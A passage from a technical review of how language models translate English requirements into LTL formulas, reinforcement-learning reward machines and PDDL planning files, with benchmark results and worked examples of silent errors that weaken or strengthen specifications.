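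Req2LTL has the model break a requirement into a tree of scopes, relations and atomic propositions, which fixed rules then turn into a formula. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 88.4 per cent, or 99 of 112. Every formula was valid, so the 13 remaining errors were all silent. Removing the automatic check on the tree lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points but made about a tenth of the formulas invalid, so the check mostly catches faults that a parser would have reported. Engineers who viewed the trees as diagrams repaired all 13 errors within ten minutes, apparently after the evaluation had shown which formulas were wrong.

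In a second study by several of the same researchers, on satellite software, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* that GPT-4o alone translated 27 of 76 requirements correctly. It translated 67 correctly when they gave it a dictionary of the satellite's variables and a set of sentence templates. Removing the templates lowered the number to 41. Removing the dictionary instead lowered it to 53, partly because the model confused variables with similar names, such as flagSP and flagSPS. The team then ran the 67 correct formulas through a verification tool, which confirmed 63 of them. They don't report running it on the nine wrong formulas, so the study doesn't show how many of those the software would also have satisfied.

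These accuracy figures depend on the reference formulas, and a reference can be just one of several plausible translations. On a set of 36 difficult sentences, Andresel and colleagues scored their translator at 50.0 per cent when they accepted only the benchmark's answer and at 63.9 per cent when they also accepted plausible alternatives. A similar correction to the aerospace results would still leave GPT-4o with many wrong formulas.

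### False alarms and false assurance

The direction of an error matters more than how much of the formula it changes, which is often a single letter. Four more reported translations illustrate this. The first is one of Req2LTL's remaining errors. The second, reported by Ma and colleagues, is from an earlier translator, nl2spec. The last two come from *RESTL*, in which Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B, a small model from 2024, to write formulas about continuous signals. The operators in these formulas carry time limits, so F[1,3] means "at some moment between 1 and 3 time units from now".

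| Requirement | Reference | Produced formula | Checker's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a waypoint command, start adjusting the heading "as soon as possible" | In the next cycle (X) | At some time (F) | False assurance |
| If the satellite signal is missing for over 12.8 seconds, switch to the star tracker immediately | In the same cycle | At some time (F) | False assurance |
| If signal z₁ falls below 0.2, signal z₂ "remains" below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later | Throughout the interval (G[1,3]) | At some moment in it (F[1,3]) | False assurance |
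| If the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse gear, brake within 2 seconds | Brake if both conditions hold | Brake for any obstacle, in any gear | False alarm |

In the third row, suppose z₁ dips below 0.2 for an instant at time 20. At time 21, z₂ is 0.25, then it jumps to 0.9 and stays there until time 23. This satisfies the produced formula because z₂ was below 0.3 at one moment, even though "remains" plainly rules out the jump. Wrong operators were the most common fault in Fang and colleagues' sample of 100 formulas from the fine-tuned model, with 39 cases. Further training that rewarded matching the reference in several respects cut these to 15.

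In the second row, nl2spec wrote "eventually" where the experts wanted "now", the reverse of GPT-4o's error in the first navigation requirement. Telling a translator always to add the missing F would correct the first requirement but make the second wrong. Ma and colleagues count confusing X with F as an outright error, because it changes what a verification tool will accept. In their satellite software a cycle lasts 128 milliseconds, so X means a delay of about an eighth of a second, while F sets no limit on the delay.

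Engineers have another chance to catch a formula that is too strong when they combine it with other requirements, because the extra demand can contradict the others. Andresel and colleagues describe a model that translated "no request shall be granted" as a ban on requests. Another requirement in the set was that some request will be made, so the consistency checker reported a conflict. A correct translation would also have left the set contradictory, but the conflict would have involved the granting of requests. Weakening a requirement can't create a contradiction, because every run that satisfied the original set still satisfies the weakened one.

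When a formula describes the system under test, making it too strong causes false alarms and making it too weak gives false assurance. These effects reverse when engineers use the formula as an assumption, as in the earlier example of the robot and the doors. If they verify an autopilot assuming that the navigation unit satisfies G(*valid* → *set*), but the real unit takes two cycles to choose its computation, the proof doesn't apply to the real craft.

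The braking example needs more caution than its label suggests. A controller built from the produced formula satisfies the reference, since it brakes whenever the reference requires it to, but it would also brake on a motorway whenever the rear radar detected a car behind. The reference permits this because it only lists a case in which the car must brake and does not ban braking without cause. A driver wants both the requirement and the ban. Compared with a formula that contained both, the produced formula is overlapping, because it admits needless braking and excludes good drives in which the car does not brake for traffic behind it. An error that makes a formula stronger than the written reference can therefore still lead to dangerous behaviour if the reference is weaker than what the user wants.

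### Fifteen requirements and six models

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, published in August 2026, Alexandra Newcomb and Omar Ochoa tested more recent models on requirements from seven industrial and university documents. Each of six models translated 15 requirements five times, with two worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 450 formulas. About 75 per cent were correct. GPT 5.2 did best with 83 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 81 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 75. GPT 5-mini came last with 63.

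The roughly 115 incorrect formulas contained 137 errors:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula may be true although the system violates the requirement | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The model defines a proposition and never uses it | 12 |
| A proposition is phrased in the negative | 8 |
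| The formula implies something the requirement does not | 7 |
| An operator is used wrongly | 6 |
| The syntax is invalid | 2 |

The 23 cases in the third row are the clearest candidates for false assurance. They make up one formula in twenty, or about a fifth of the incorrect ones. The true number of weak formulas could be higher, because most of the categories don't show whether the error weakens or strengthens the formula. A missing phrase weakens a formula if the phrase stated a duty, but strengthens it if the phrase limited when the duty applies, as the one about reverse gear did. A missing G weakens a formula, and a missing F usually strengthens it. Some of the formulas marked incorrect may have been harmless, because a negative or unused proposition doesn't necessarily change a formula's meaning.

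Two requirements caused many of the errors. One allows only the person who started a call to talk, while the other users may only listen. Models got this right 27 per cent of the time, and they often failed because they covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. A system in which everybody talks would satisfy a formula that lets the caller talk but doesn't restrict the other users.

The other is the manual override from the previous section, in which models often moved the exception into the if-part of the rule. GPT-4o did the same with "unless" in the navigation requirement. The change was nearly harmless there, because that exception only ends a duty, after which the formula requires nothing. The exception to the override includes a prohibition, which is lost when the exception moves into the if-part. The two sentences have much the same grammar, so a translator has to understand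 what each exception is for to tell them apart.

The researchers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to the results. One requirement was rated hard, but all six models translated it correctly every time. It describes a system that retries a failed connection until one of several stopping conditions occurs, which maps directly onto an if-then rule and an until operator. The models seldom got the override requirement right, though it was rated only medium.

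### What newer models change

The rise from GPT-4o's 44 per cent on the aerospace requirements to about 75 per cent here is not a clean measure of progress, because the sentences, prompts and graders all differ. The aerospace requirements are also confidential, so outside researchers can't easily rerun the old test. Other benchmarks give a better idea of what has improved.

Models now have little room to improve on short, clear sentences. When Saha and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 five examples and a list of propositions, average accuracy on four established test sets ranged from 76 to 90 per cent. Many of the apparent mistakes came from ambiguous English. For example, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" leaves unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 before it reaches AP1. After the researchers removed such cases from two of the sets, accuracy rose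 from 86 to 93 per cent on one and from 77 to 97 per cent on the other.

Language models still often mistranslate complicated formulas. The benchmark by Bayat and colleagues contains 5,900 sentences that describe randomly generated formulas, some with up to nine nested temporal operators. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 translated 63 per cent correctly, slightly fewer than Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, and as the automata built from them grew. The length of the English sentence affected accuracy much less. This fits the aerospace results, in which the model identified the propositions but failed to preserve the structure.

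Real legal text combines length, nesting and ambiguity. Saha and colleagues also had the two models translate sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, and ran each model at two settings to get four formulas per section. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25 per cent of the sections, compared with 87 per cent of the sentences in one of the short test sets. For the other 75 per cent of sections, at least one formula was wrong or the law had more than one reading.

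The researchers' own system, which compares such candidates and revises them, settled on a formula for 107 of 108 sections. To test each formula, they took one run that it forbids and asked human raters whether the law forbids that run too. One formula could not be tested because it was true of every possible run, which is as weak as a formula can be. For 89 of the other 106, most raters were sure that the law forbade the run. This test can expose a formula that is too strong, because such a formula forbids some lawful behaviour, but a formula that is too weak always passes, because everything it forbids is against the law.

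## Reward machines written by language models for reinforcement learning

In the aerospace cases, a wrong formula could do damage only once somebody relied on the checker's result. A reinforcement learner uses its specification directly, so an error in the specification shapes what it learns to do.

Many researchers write such specifications as reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018. These are automata whose transitions give rewards. Designing one by hand takes expertise, so researchers have started to use language models to translate instructions into reward machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write them for grid puzzles, a Minecraft-like game and a simulated robot arm.

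### A machine for a key and a door

In one of the puzzles, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. GPT-4o's machine for it has four states:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | The agent has the key | Key in hand | 0.2 |
| Key in hand | A door is open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Key in hand | The agent no longer has the key | No key | −0.2 |
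| Door open | The agent is at the goal | Finished | 1.0 |

Anything else that happens leaves the machine in its current state and pays nothing.

The events come from a labelling function, which here consists of four short pieces of Python code that GPT-4o also wrote. One checks whether the agent is carrying a key, and another searches the grid for an open door. This code runs on the new state of the grid after every step. If an event on one of the transitions from the machine's current state has occurred, the machine takes that transition and the agent receives its reward. An agent that does everything in order receives a total reward of 1.5. If it drops the key before opening the door, it loses the 0.2 it had gained and has to pick the key up again.

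Like the planners described earlier, the learner works on the product of the environment and the reward machine. It needs both when the environment alone doesn't show what has already happened. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's position on entering the office is the same with or without the coffee, so a learner that knew only positions could not predict the reward. The reward machine's state records whether the agent has already visited the coffee machine, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then work on the position and that state together.

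### What three errors would teach the agent

Small changes to the DoorKey machine show how an error in it affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose at first that the machine is the only source of reward.

If the translator leaves out the last step and treats the open door as the end of the task, the agent learns to fetch the key and open the door but has no reason to go through it. If the translator leaves out the key step instead, the best behaviour is the same, because the door is locked and the agent needs the key anyway. The locked door makes up for the omission, as the layout of the test building did for the delivery robot. On a map where the door is already unlocked, the agent would ignore the key.

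A wrong transition can be worse than a missing one. Suppose dropping the key returns the machine to its first state but carries no penalty. The agent can then drop the key and pick it up again indefinitely, earning 0.2 for each pickup. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used for these puzzles, a hundred steps of this give a discounted return of about 6.4, compared with at most 1.5 for completing the task.

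The labelling function can be wrong even when every transition is right. GPT-4o's code for the last event checks that the agent is on a goal square, but not that the square is green. The code works in DoorKey because there is only one goal. On a map with a red goal square closer to the door, the agent would go to the red one and collect the full reward.

In *ARM-FM*, however, the machine is not the only source of reward. The learner receives the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's own, which in DoorKey is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If the environment pays only for the green square, this extra reward corrects two of the three errors:

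| Error | Machine's reward alone | With the environment's reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ends at the open door | Opens the door and stops | Goes on to the goal |
| Dropping the key costs nothing | Picks up and drops the key repeatedly | Still does so, since 6.4 exceeds 2.5 |
| Code accepts a goal of any colour | Goes to the red square | Ends at the green square |

The environment's reward can therefore offset the reward from a wrong machine, but only if it is large enough. In the middle row, the machine's reward for the wrong behaviour is so large that a true reward of 1 doesn't change the outcome.

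### How ARM-FM writes and tests its machines

ARM-FM uses two language models, a generator and a critic, in a loop. The generator proposes a machine, and the critic checks it for missing events, unreachable states, unpunished setbacks and reward amounts that an agent could exploit. The generator then revises the machine. The labelling code has its own generator and critic prompts. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

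DoorKey needed three rounds and no human correction, but a person had to correct the machine in three of the seven environments the paper lists. In an unlocking puzzle, the first machine did not account for the agent dropping the key. In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches side rooms for a key, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot-arm tasks, the reward values led the arm to learn only part of the task, such as grasping an object without moving it to its destination. A person rescaled the values and left the events unchanged. The faulty machine did teach the wrong behaviour in this last case, but the fault was in the reward values rather than the meaning of any event.

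In three difficult grid puzzles, including KeyCorridor, a standard learner with a reward machine earned nearly the maximum reward. The same learner without the machine made no progress, nor did a version with a curiosity bonus or a language model that chose the actions itself. In the Minecraft-like game, the agent with a reward machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. A learner rewarded only for the diamond barely began this sequence. The robot arm succeeded more often with a reward machine in most of its tasks.

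One training curve shows how the two rewards worked together. In a puzzle with two locked doors, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards for keys and doors. Once it did so reliably, its success rate on the real goal rose sharply. The machine's rewards got the agent close enough to the goal to encounter the environment's reward, and the agent learned the rest of the task from that.

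Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested how often language models write correct machines. They took 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a generator of grid puzzles, and had several open models write a machine, labelling code and instructions for each task. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the results were correct, and no person corrected them. Larger models scored much better, and at least one model was better at writing machines than at writing labelling code.

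This is fairly weak evidence of correctness. The judge belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the best generators, and two related models may well misread a task in the same way. The judge also read the machines without running them. A stricter test would have run each machine alongside the environment's own test for success, on the same episodes, and counted how often they disagreed. This was possible because XLand-MiniGrid defines every task formally, from a fixed list of goals and rules. The experiment that trained one agent on several tasks at once used only ten of the 1,000 tasks, so the judge's verdict is the only evidence for nearly all of these machines.

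### What the optimality guarantee assumes

The paper guarantees that a policy that is optimal for a good reward machine is also optimal for the original task, under two conditions. The machine must contain no loop that gives a positive total reward, and the reward for finishing must exceed everything the agent can collect without finishing.

The proof also depends on a third, unstated condition: the machine must reach its final state exactly when the agent achieves the real goal. This may not hold when a language model has translated the machine from English. A machine for a different task can meet both stated conditions, and the guarantee would then apply to the wrong task.

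The appendix prints the machines, and several of them do not meet these conditions:

- The KeyCorridor machine finishes when the agent opens the red door, although the task is to reach a goal beyond it. The labelling code includes a function for reaching the goal, but no transition uses it.
- In the puzzle with two locked doors, entering the last room finishes the machine for a reward of 0.3. Picking up the ball pays 1, but the agent normally has to enter the room to get it, and by then the machine has finished.
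- The robot-arm machine pays 0.2 when the arm comes near an object and 0.4 when it grasps it, and charges 0.4 when it lets go. Letting go takes the machine back to the very first state, so the arm can earn the 0.2 for being near again. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping makes a profit of 0.2.

The paper states that all its machines are free of profitable loops, but the robot-arm machine as printed has one. Twelve rounds of it pay 2.4, slightly more than the 2.3 for carrying the object to its destination after grasping it. The loop need not ruin training, because each round also delays the larger rewards, and with discounting it is worthwhile only if the arm can drop and regrasp an object quickly. Sending the machine back one state instead of two would remove the profit. (The machine for the Minecraft-like game has a different oddity: it assigns the rewards for stone, iron and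 diamond to transitions that don't exist. This may just be a misprint.)

None of this undermines the paper's results. Creus Castanyer and colleagues use the machine to guide the agent towards a goal that the environment already rewards, and a machine that stops at the door is still useful for that. But the KeyCorridor agent's near-perfect score doesn't establish that its machine describes the task. An agent trained on that machine alone could collect every reward without reaching the goal.

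### How a second reward exposes a wrong automaton

The language model has a smaller role in LARL-RM, the method introduced in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5-Turbo writes an automaton that describes which sequences of events could earn a reward. The environment gives rewards according to a true reward machine, which the learner can't see. The learner estimates that machine by choosing the smallest one that reproduces its stored runs and is compatible with the language model's automaton.

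The learner then trains with this guess and compares the rewards it predicts with the rewards the environment gives. If they differ on some run, the learner stores that run as a counterexample and builds a new guess. If the environment rewarded a run that the automaton ruled out, the software also adds the run to the prompt and requests a new automaton from the language model. After a fixed number of such requests, the learner continues without the language model.

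In one of the paper's two case studies, a simulated car has to reach an intersection, b, while obeying the traffic rules. The true machine accepts any route, but the language model's automaton was too strong because it required the car to pass through another intersection, J, first. A run that the automaton excluded earned a reward, which exposed the error, and the next automaton no longer mentioned J. The learner still reached the optimal policy sooner than it did without an automaton. Across the two case studies, the method sped up learning by about 30 per cent.

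By the paper's definition, an automaton is incompatible with the true machine only if it excludes a run that earns a reward. The test for rejecting an automaton therefore never flags one that is too weak, even if it accepts every possible run. A weak automaton gives the learner less help but does no harm here, because the learner's own machine must also reproduce the runs that earned nothing.

The paper proves that LARL-RM finds an optimal policy with probability 1, even if the language model gives the worst possible advice. The proof needs the following:

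- The learner observes the true rewards.
- It keeps exploring, so that over unlimited training it tries every possible run again and again.
- Episodes are long enough. The required length is the larger of 2·M·(A + 1)·D and M·(A + 1)², where M, A and D are the sizes of the environment, the true machine and the largest automaton from the language model. For an environment with 25 states, a true machine with three and an automaton with four, this comes to 800 steps.

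Even then, the learned machine is certain to match the true one only on event sequences that can occur in the training environment. In the delivery robot's test building, everyone who enters the corridor passes the right desk, so the robot never enters it without clearance. A learner trained there could satisfy the theorem and still have a machine that rewards entering without clearance in another building.

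The first condition, observing the true rewards, matters most for mistranslated objectives. Suppose a learner tests the delivery formula with the missing G against true rewards. The formula predicts a reward of 0.815 for the direct route, but the environment gives 0, so a single trip reveals the error. If the formula also generates the reward, the learner predicts 0.815 and receives 0.815. The predicted and received rewards then agree on every run, and no amount of exploration can produce a counterexample.

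Correction therefore needs a second source of reward that doesn't depend on the translation, such as a score built into a game or a person who marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward doesn't have to be detailed. A single mark at the end of each episode was enough for the grid puzzles. But people often translate an instruction because nobody has written a reward for the task, and then there may be no second source.

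### Agents that act on wrong labels

Correct rewards during training don't fully protect an agent whose labelling function is wrong. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained agents with correct rewards but without correct labels. Each agent had to estimate the machine's state from imperfect detectors and base its actions partly on that estimate.

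In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. A nearby square contains worthless iron pyrite, which the detector gives a 60 per cent chance of being gold. The simplest method treats any event with a probability of at least 50 per cent as having happened. With this method, the robot often dug up the pyrite and went straight to the depot. It earned nothing for this, but the lack of reward was hard to learn from because, on the way to the depot, the robot's position and its estimate of the reward machine's state could be the same whether it was carrying gold or pyrite.

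A more careful method keeps the probabilities but treats repeated readings as independent. If a square has a 30 per cent chance of containing gold, the estimated chance of having found some is 30 per cent after one dig, 51 per cent after two and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. But every dig in the same square gives the same result, so the true chance stays at 30 per cent. The robot dug in the same square repeatedly, and its estimate kept rising.

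The same mistake affected a cleaning agent that had to finish the kitchen chores before leaving the house. It often stayed in the foyer, where it couldn't see the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the chores were done rose with every step. In a driving task, an agent using the simplest method and a forward-facing camera often reversed through a red light. The camera didn't show the light when the agent entered the junction backwards, so the estimate didn't reflect the uncertainty about whether the agent had broken the rule.

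Li and colleagues largely solved these problems by training a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history of observations. Agents that used it performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. But the model must be trained on examples labelled with the true machine state, and someone has to supply them for each new task.

Even very accurate detectors can mislead when the event they detect is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, on a grid where two of 108 squares have a coffee machine. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would fire 198 times at a coffee machine and 106 times elsewhere. So when it fires, there is only a 65 per cent chance that the square has a coffee machine.

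Parac and colleagues developed a method that learns the reward machine itself from such doubtful readings, giving less weight to the less certain ones. Its agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information, which would again be a second source of reward.

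### Training on the machine alone

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the researchers behind the gold-mining study, removes the environment's reward. The agent first learns a labelling function from recorded examples. It then trains only on the rewards that a reward machine outputs when given the labels this function produces. The researchers score the finished policy with the true labels, which the agent never sees during this training.

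The machines in these experiments were handwritten and correct, so the comparison measures errors in the labels and in learning, but not in translation. In a grid world with coloured shapes, the agents scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the three tasks with a maximum score of 1. In a simulation of a robot arm with drawers and boxes, they averaged 0.61 out of 1 on a task that required finding and lifting a green box.

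For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from observations, without a reward machine or labels. In the robot simulation, agents trained on these predictions had high predicted returns but almost no true return. The delivery robot also had a healthy reward curve while failing its task, but in the simulation the researchers had a true score that revealed the failure.

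In a separate test in the same paper, the researchers described four of the grid-world tasks in English, asked GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, to write each machine five times, and checked the results by hand. o3 got all of them right. GPT-4o got three tasks right every time but failed all five attempts at the fourth, in which the agent must visit both red objects, then both blue ones, then both green ones. Visiting an object out of order ends the episode with no reward. A correct machine for this task has about ten states and 18 transitions, and each of GPT-4o's five attempts at it had a single wrong transition that changed what the machine rewarded.

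Li and colleagues did not train any agent on those five machines. None of the five papers discussed above trains a policy with a mistranslated machine or formula as its only objective and then measures performance on the intended task. The KeyCorridor and robot-arm agents come closest, but they also received the environment's true reward. It is therefore still unknown how often a one-transition error of this kind leads to a visibly wrong policy. An error that allows an early visit to a green object, for instance, matters only when going there early shortens the route. The grid world places its objects at random in every episode, so the same wrong machine would probably produce correct behaviour in some episodes and violations in others.

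## Planning problems that are solvable but are not the problem described

The environment's own reward may still correct an error in a reward machine, but a planner usually has only one description of its task, so nothing corrects a mistake in that description.

Many planners read tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. As Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) explain in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, a PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (such as "x is on y") and the possible actions. The problem file lists one task's objects, initial state and goal. An expert can write a domain file once and reuse it for hundreds of tasks, but every task needs its own problem file, so developers often have a language model write it.

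*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of a plan. A state s is the set of facts true at one moment. An action a can run only when its preconditions are true. It makes the facts in add(a) true and those in del(a) false, so the next state is (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to any state containing all the goal facts. A fact missing from the initial state is therefore false, but a fact missing from the goal may be true or false when the plan ends.

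### A tower with a missing fact

Suppose a robot arm can move one block at a time. Block C is on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The instruction is "Build a tower with A on B and B on C". The table below shows what happens when the problem file is correct and when it contains one of three errors.

| Problem file | Planner's result | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Six actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B | Builds the tower |
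| Goal omits "B on C" | Four actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up A, stack it on B | Puts A on B and leaves C on the table |
| Initial state omits "C is clear" | No plan | Nothing |
| Initial state wrongly has C on the table and A clear | Four actions: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B | Gets stuck at the third action because C is on top of A |

Of the three faulty files, only the one missing "C is clear" produces an error message. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and the arm can lift only clear blocks. The other two files each have a valid plan. VAL, a program that checks plans, wouldn't catch their errors, because it tests each plan against the same faulty file.

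A planner's failure can never reveal that a fact is missing from the goal, because the omission only weakens the goal. If the original problem had a solution, the new one does too, and often a shorter one.

### How Planetarium compares two problems

Planetarium is a benchmark of 145,918 English task descriptions, each with a correct problem file. The tasks come from three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms (Gripper) and painting floor tiles (Floor Tile). A model receives the description and the domain file, and writes the problem file. Zuo and colleagues' software then decides whether this file describes the same problem as the reference:

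1. It turns both files into graphs with a node for each object and each fact. Labelled edges connect a fact to its objects, so "A on B" differs from "B on A".
2. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states. For the tower, "A on B" and "B on C" imply that C is on the table, A is clear and the arm is empty. A goal with two facts and a goal with all five are therefore equivalent. A goal that says only "A on B" stays different, because B could be on the table or on C.
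3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical, so the names of the blocks don't matter.

If a description asks for a tower of three blocks without saying which, the software compares the initial states and the goals separately, so it accepts any three blocks. Zuo and colleagues prove that the method judges two problems equivalent if and only if they are equivalent. However, step 2 needs rules written for each domain, which limits the method to the three domains.

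Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1 per cent were parseable and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The silent class is the 69.6 per cent of files that a planner could solve but that differed from the problem described. The parser and planner would have rejected only 5.6 per cent of the files, although 75.2 per cent were wrong.

Some of these errors were probably harmless. GPT-4o often declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. The benchmark also has faults. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that 3,086 floor-tile descriptions contradict their reference files. That is half of the floor-tile tasks and about a fifth of the test set. If these faults were present in 2024, faithful translations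 of those descriptions would have counted as wrong. Even with credit for all of them, GPT-4o would have scored below 45 per cent.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models translate nearly all of these problems correctly. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 Planetarium tasks each. Without a worked example in the prompt, 93 per cent of GPT-5.5's first attempts and 97 per cent of Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the reference, and repair raised Opus 4.7's score to 100 per cent. That perfect score suggests that the sample contained few or none of the faulty floor-tile descriptions, so the sample may have been easier than the full benchmark.

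The results are less clear for PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language that adds time, numerical quantities and a metric to minimise or maximise. GPT-5.5's files passed all of Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks in 98 per cent of cases, but only 7 per cent matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93 and 25 per cent. No equivalence test exists for these domains, so the researchers used a stricter comparison. It allows different object names but otherwise requires the same facts and metric, so a file that fails it may still describe the right task.

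One of the examples is a real error, though. A planetary rover had to collect a soil sample, transmit the data and "minimize the recharge counter". The file from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, defined the counter but left out the instruction to minimise it. A planner can therefore solve the problem with a plan that recharges more often than necessary.

Another kind of silent error occurs when the domain can't express the request. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals for testing video games, half of which couldn't be expressed with the available predicates and objects. Six models from 2025 were given the rest of the task and wrote only the goal. Between 92 and 96 per cent of their answers were correct, and only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. But in 18 of the 270 cases where a model should have answered that the goal couldn't be expressed, it wrote one anyway. This had happened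 more often before the prompt listed possible reasons for refusing.

### Judging the plan instead of the file

Planetarium needs a reference file. Without one, a developer might inspect the plan, but the plan can also be misleading. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in hierarchical planning, where a planner uses recipes called methods to break a large task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain.

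They sort failures into four categories. In the first three, the software can't read the model's output, the planner can't load it, or the planner finds no plan. In the fourth, "Incorrect Plan Found", the planner finds a plan that is wrong, and neither the parser nor the planner can detect the error. In their example, a method for moving a block to the table lacks the subtask of unstacking the block first. The planner still finds a plan, but it probably misses a step.

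Comparing the plan with a known correct one doesn't show whether the description is correct, because an equally good description may produce a different plan and a description of another task may produce the same one. Puerta-Merino and colleagues therefore counted solvable outputs without checking how many were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, produced 401 solvable descriptions in ordinary PDDL for 2,270 tasks and 17 in the hierarchical version. These figures are upper limits on the number of correct descriptions.

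Running the plan in a separate simulation gives better evidence. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, had a language model write both the domain and the problem file. They ran each plan in an environment the model had never seen, and counted a success only if every action was possible and the final state met the real goal. PDDLCoder succeeded on 89.6 per cent of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3 per cent for earlier methods of writing PDDL. This test would expose both silent errors in the blocks example, because the arm would either get stuck or leave B on the table.

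A lucky starting position can still hide an error, as the delivery robot's test building did. If B already stands on C, a planner given the goal that omits "B on C" still builds the correct tower. Laule and colleagues therefore do not claim that their files are equivalent to the originals.

### Repair that stops at the first plan

Many systems return error messages to the model and prompt it for a corrected file. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical repair loop. A validator checks the syntax and a planner tries to solve the problem. If either step fails, the software turns the error log into a request for a small edit. The loop stops when the planner finds a plan or after five rounds.

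In one example, a delivery problem lists the truck, the package, the starting place and the destination, but leaves out a road between two places. The truck can't move, so the planner fails. The feedback points to the missing road, and the model adds it.

This repair is correct because the road should have been there. But suppose the only bridge to the destination had been described as closed. The correct file would contain no connection, and the planner would be right to find no plan. The loop would treat this as an error and prompt the model for another edit. If the model added the road, the plan would route the truck over a closed bridge and the loop would stop. A faithful file for an impossible task is unsolvable, so the loop can end only with an unfaithful file or after its last round. Rosa and colleagues' repair prompt has a similar bias, since it requires a file that is both faithful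 and solvable.

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark can't reveal this bias because they generated about 1.7 million tasks and kept only the roughly 460,000 that their planner could solve. In a test drawn from these tasks, an unsolvable file is always wrong, so a request to make it solvable is never a mistake.

Even on these tasks, repair changed rather little. The table gives percentages for their fine-tuned models before and after repair. The planner success rates include only files that could be parsed.

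| Model | Planner success | Overlap with reference facts | Agreement with reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80.1 → 80.7 | 82.5 → 82.8 | 80.1 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 → 78.9 | 81.2 → 80.8 | 77.0 → 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.6 → 58.3 | 55.2 → 57.0 | 56.0 → 58.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.7 → 37.6 | 29.2 → 31.5 | 30.5 → 38.4 |

The overlap rose less than planner success for every model and fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. This measure is rather insensitive, because adding one road can make a problem solvable without changing the overlap much. Agreement with the reference plan improved for all four models, which suggests that some repairs restored the intended task.

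### When repair damages a correct file

Rosa and colleagues' loop has a stricter stopping condition. A file must pass the parser, the planner and VAL, and a critic (a language model that compares the file with the description) must also approve it. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before and after up to two repairs, again in per cent and without a worked example in the prompt. AutoPlanBench is another collection of planning tasks.

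| Tasks | Passes all checks | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 33.3 → 50.0 | 18.3 → 26.7 |
| AutoPlanBench, domains with an equivalence test | 64.9 → 77.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 |
| AutoPlanBench, other domains | 40.0 → 41.7 | 66.7 → 56.7 |
| PDDL 2.1 | 35.0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |

Repair raised the faithfulness of the Planetarium files, but only half as much as it raised acceptance. In the third row, at least six of the 60 files matched the reference before repair, and so didn't need it, but no longer matched afterwards. Some of these may still have been adequate after repair, since this row uses the strict comparison.

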